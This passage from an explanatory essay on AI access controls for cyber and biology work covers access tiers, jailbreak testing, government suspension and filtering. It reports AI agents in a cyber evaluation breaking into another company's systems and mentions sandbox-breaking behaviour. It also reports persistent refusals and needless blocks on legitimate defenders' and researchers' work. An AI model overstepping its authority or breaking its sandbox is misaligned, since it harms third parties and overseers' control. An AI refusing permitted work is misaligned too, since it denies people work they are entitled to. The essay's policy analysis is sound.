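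OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for approved security workers. The Blue tier removes the outer filters from general models, and the Red tier gives access to models trained specially for cyber work. Users in both tiers undergo identity checks and monitoring, and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

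The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and only 2.0% with the outer filters removed, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95%.

The companies keep changing these restrictions. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it had recently expanded both access programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1 in early testing. OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6 Cyber, according to a headline carried by Business Today's *Anthropic launches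 Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

### How well the restrictions hold

Users can try to get around these restrictions with "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into answering. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning one that works on many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

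Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts. Anthropic says it does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

These results are encouraging, but nearly all of them come from the companies selling the models. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's model safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, even though they block far fewer requests. That could be true if the classifiers have become more accurate, but the published figures do not show it.

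Controlling access also leaves the dangerous capability in the weights. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos as well, since they are the same model, whereas someone who stole a filtered model would not get the knowledge that was filtered out. Customer tiers do not protect against what a model does inside the company, a problem that centrifuge suppliers do not have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, with no malicious customer involved. OpenAI has since added monitoring that can stop Astra when it appears to exceed its authority.

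### A black box that the supplier can switch off

Access to a hosted model resembles a black-box enrichment plant, but the supplier's control is stronger because the machines stay in its own buildings. The limit on use is weaker because an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched above 20%, while a classifier has to infer from a few lines of text whether someone is defending a network or attacking it.

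The supplier's government can also use that control. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. DW reports that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the government lifted it about three weeks later.

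The episode showed that a supplier can withdraw a hosted model within days. It also gave foreign customers the same reason to distrust American supply that India had after losing American fuel for its Tarapur reactors. A company that lost access to Fable could switch to an open-weight model, which no government can withdraw.

### Why biology is easier to withhold than hacking

Dangerous facts about biology are well suited to being filtered out of training data because few people need them and relatively few documents contain them. Models can learn to be rude, however, from ordinary documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why filtering works for precise knowledge but has not reliably made models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests.

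Even in biology, the range of dangerous capabilities may be widening. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In June it extended the block to most biology and chemistry, partly because its models had become better at real research. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Removing documents about weapons from the training data probably would not eliminate an ability that comes from general reasoning.

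The wider block also hinders useful work, because the same skill could help someone design a treatment or a dangerous virus. Anthropic has since reduced unnecessary blocks on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%, but it still sends research questions to weaker models unless the user has joined its life-sciences programme.

Cyber skill is harder to separate because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Removing it from the training data would also remove much of what a model learns about how programs fail, which ordinary programmers need. None of the three studies of filtering and removable parameters tried to remove cyber skill, and Chen and colleagues treated coding as an ability to preserve.

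Anthropic has tried to separate finding flaws from exploiting them by allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code but not to write exploits. This helps most defenders, who mainly need to know what to repair. But an attacker could find a flaw with Fable and write the exploit with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Some defenders also need exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair works.

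### The defenders' objection

Security workers complain that restrictions meant for attackers also obstruct their own work. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers met "persistent refusals" from an earlier cyber model, which completed only 57% of advanced requests even for approved users. OpenAI also expected Astra's checks to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work unrelated to cyber security.

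Their stronger argument is about timing. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, and attackers can use them without anyone's permission. OpenAI therefore argues that trusted defenders should get the best tools before attackers have equally good ones. Fortune reports that the company sees defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. If restrictions only delay attackers by some months, the delay helps only the defenders who have access during that time.

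Access appears to bring real gains, though the figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for the cheaper Opus 5.5 with its model safeguards off. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws.

Vetting tends to favour organisations with the staff and standing to apply. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may find it harder to qualify than a large security company, and foreign defenders could not use Mythos 5.1 at all when it launched. Claude Security, an Anthropic service that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, partly addresses this problem. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the cyber programme. They receive the list of flaws but not unrestricted use of the model, so this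 is the closest of these arrangements to black-box enrichment.

The objection is convincing against blocking all cyber work, but less convincing against releasing a model in stages, as long as the people who repair important software get access early. OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra, so outsiders cannot check whether those organisations include such people.
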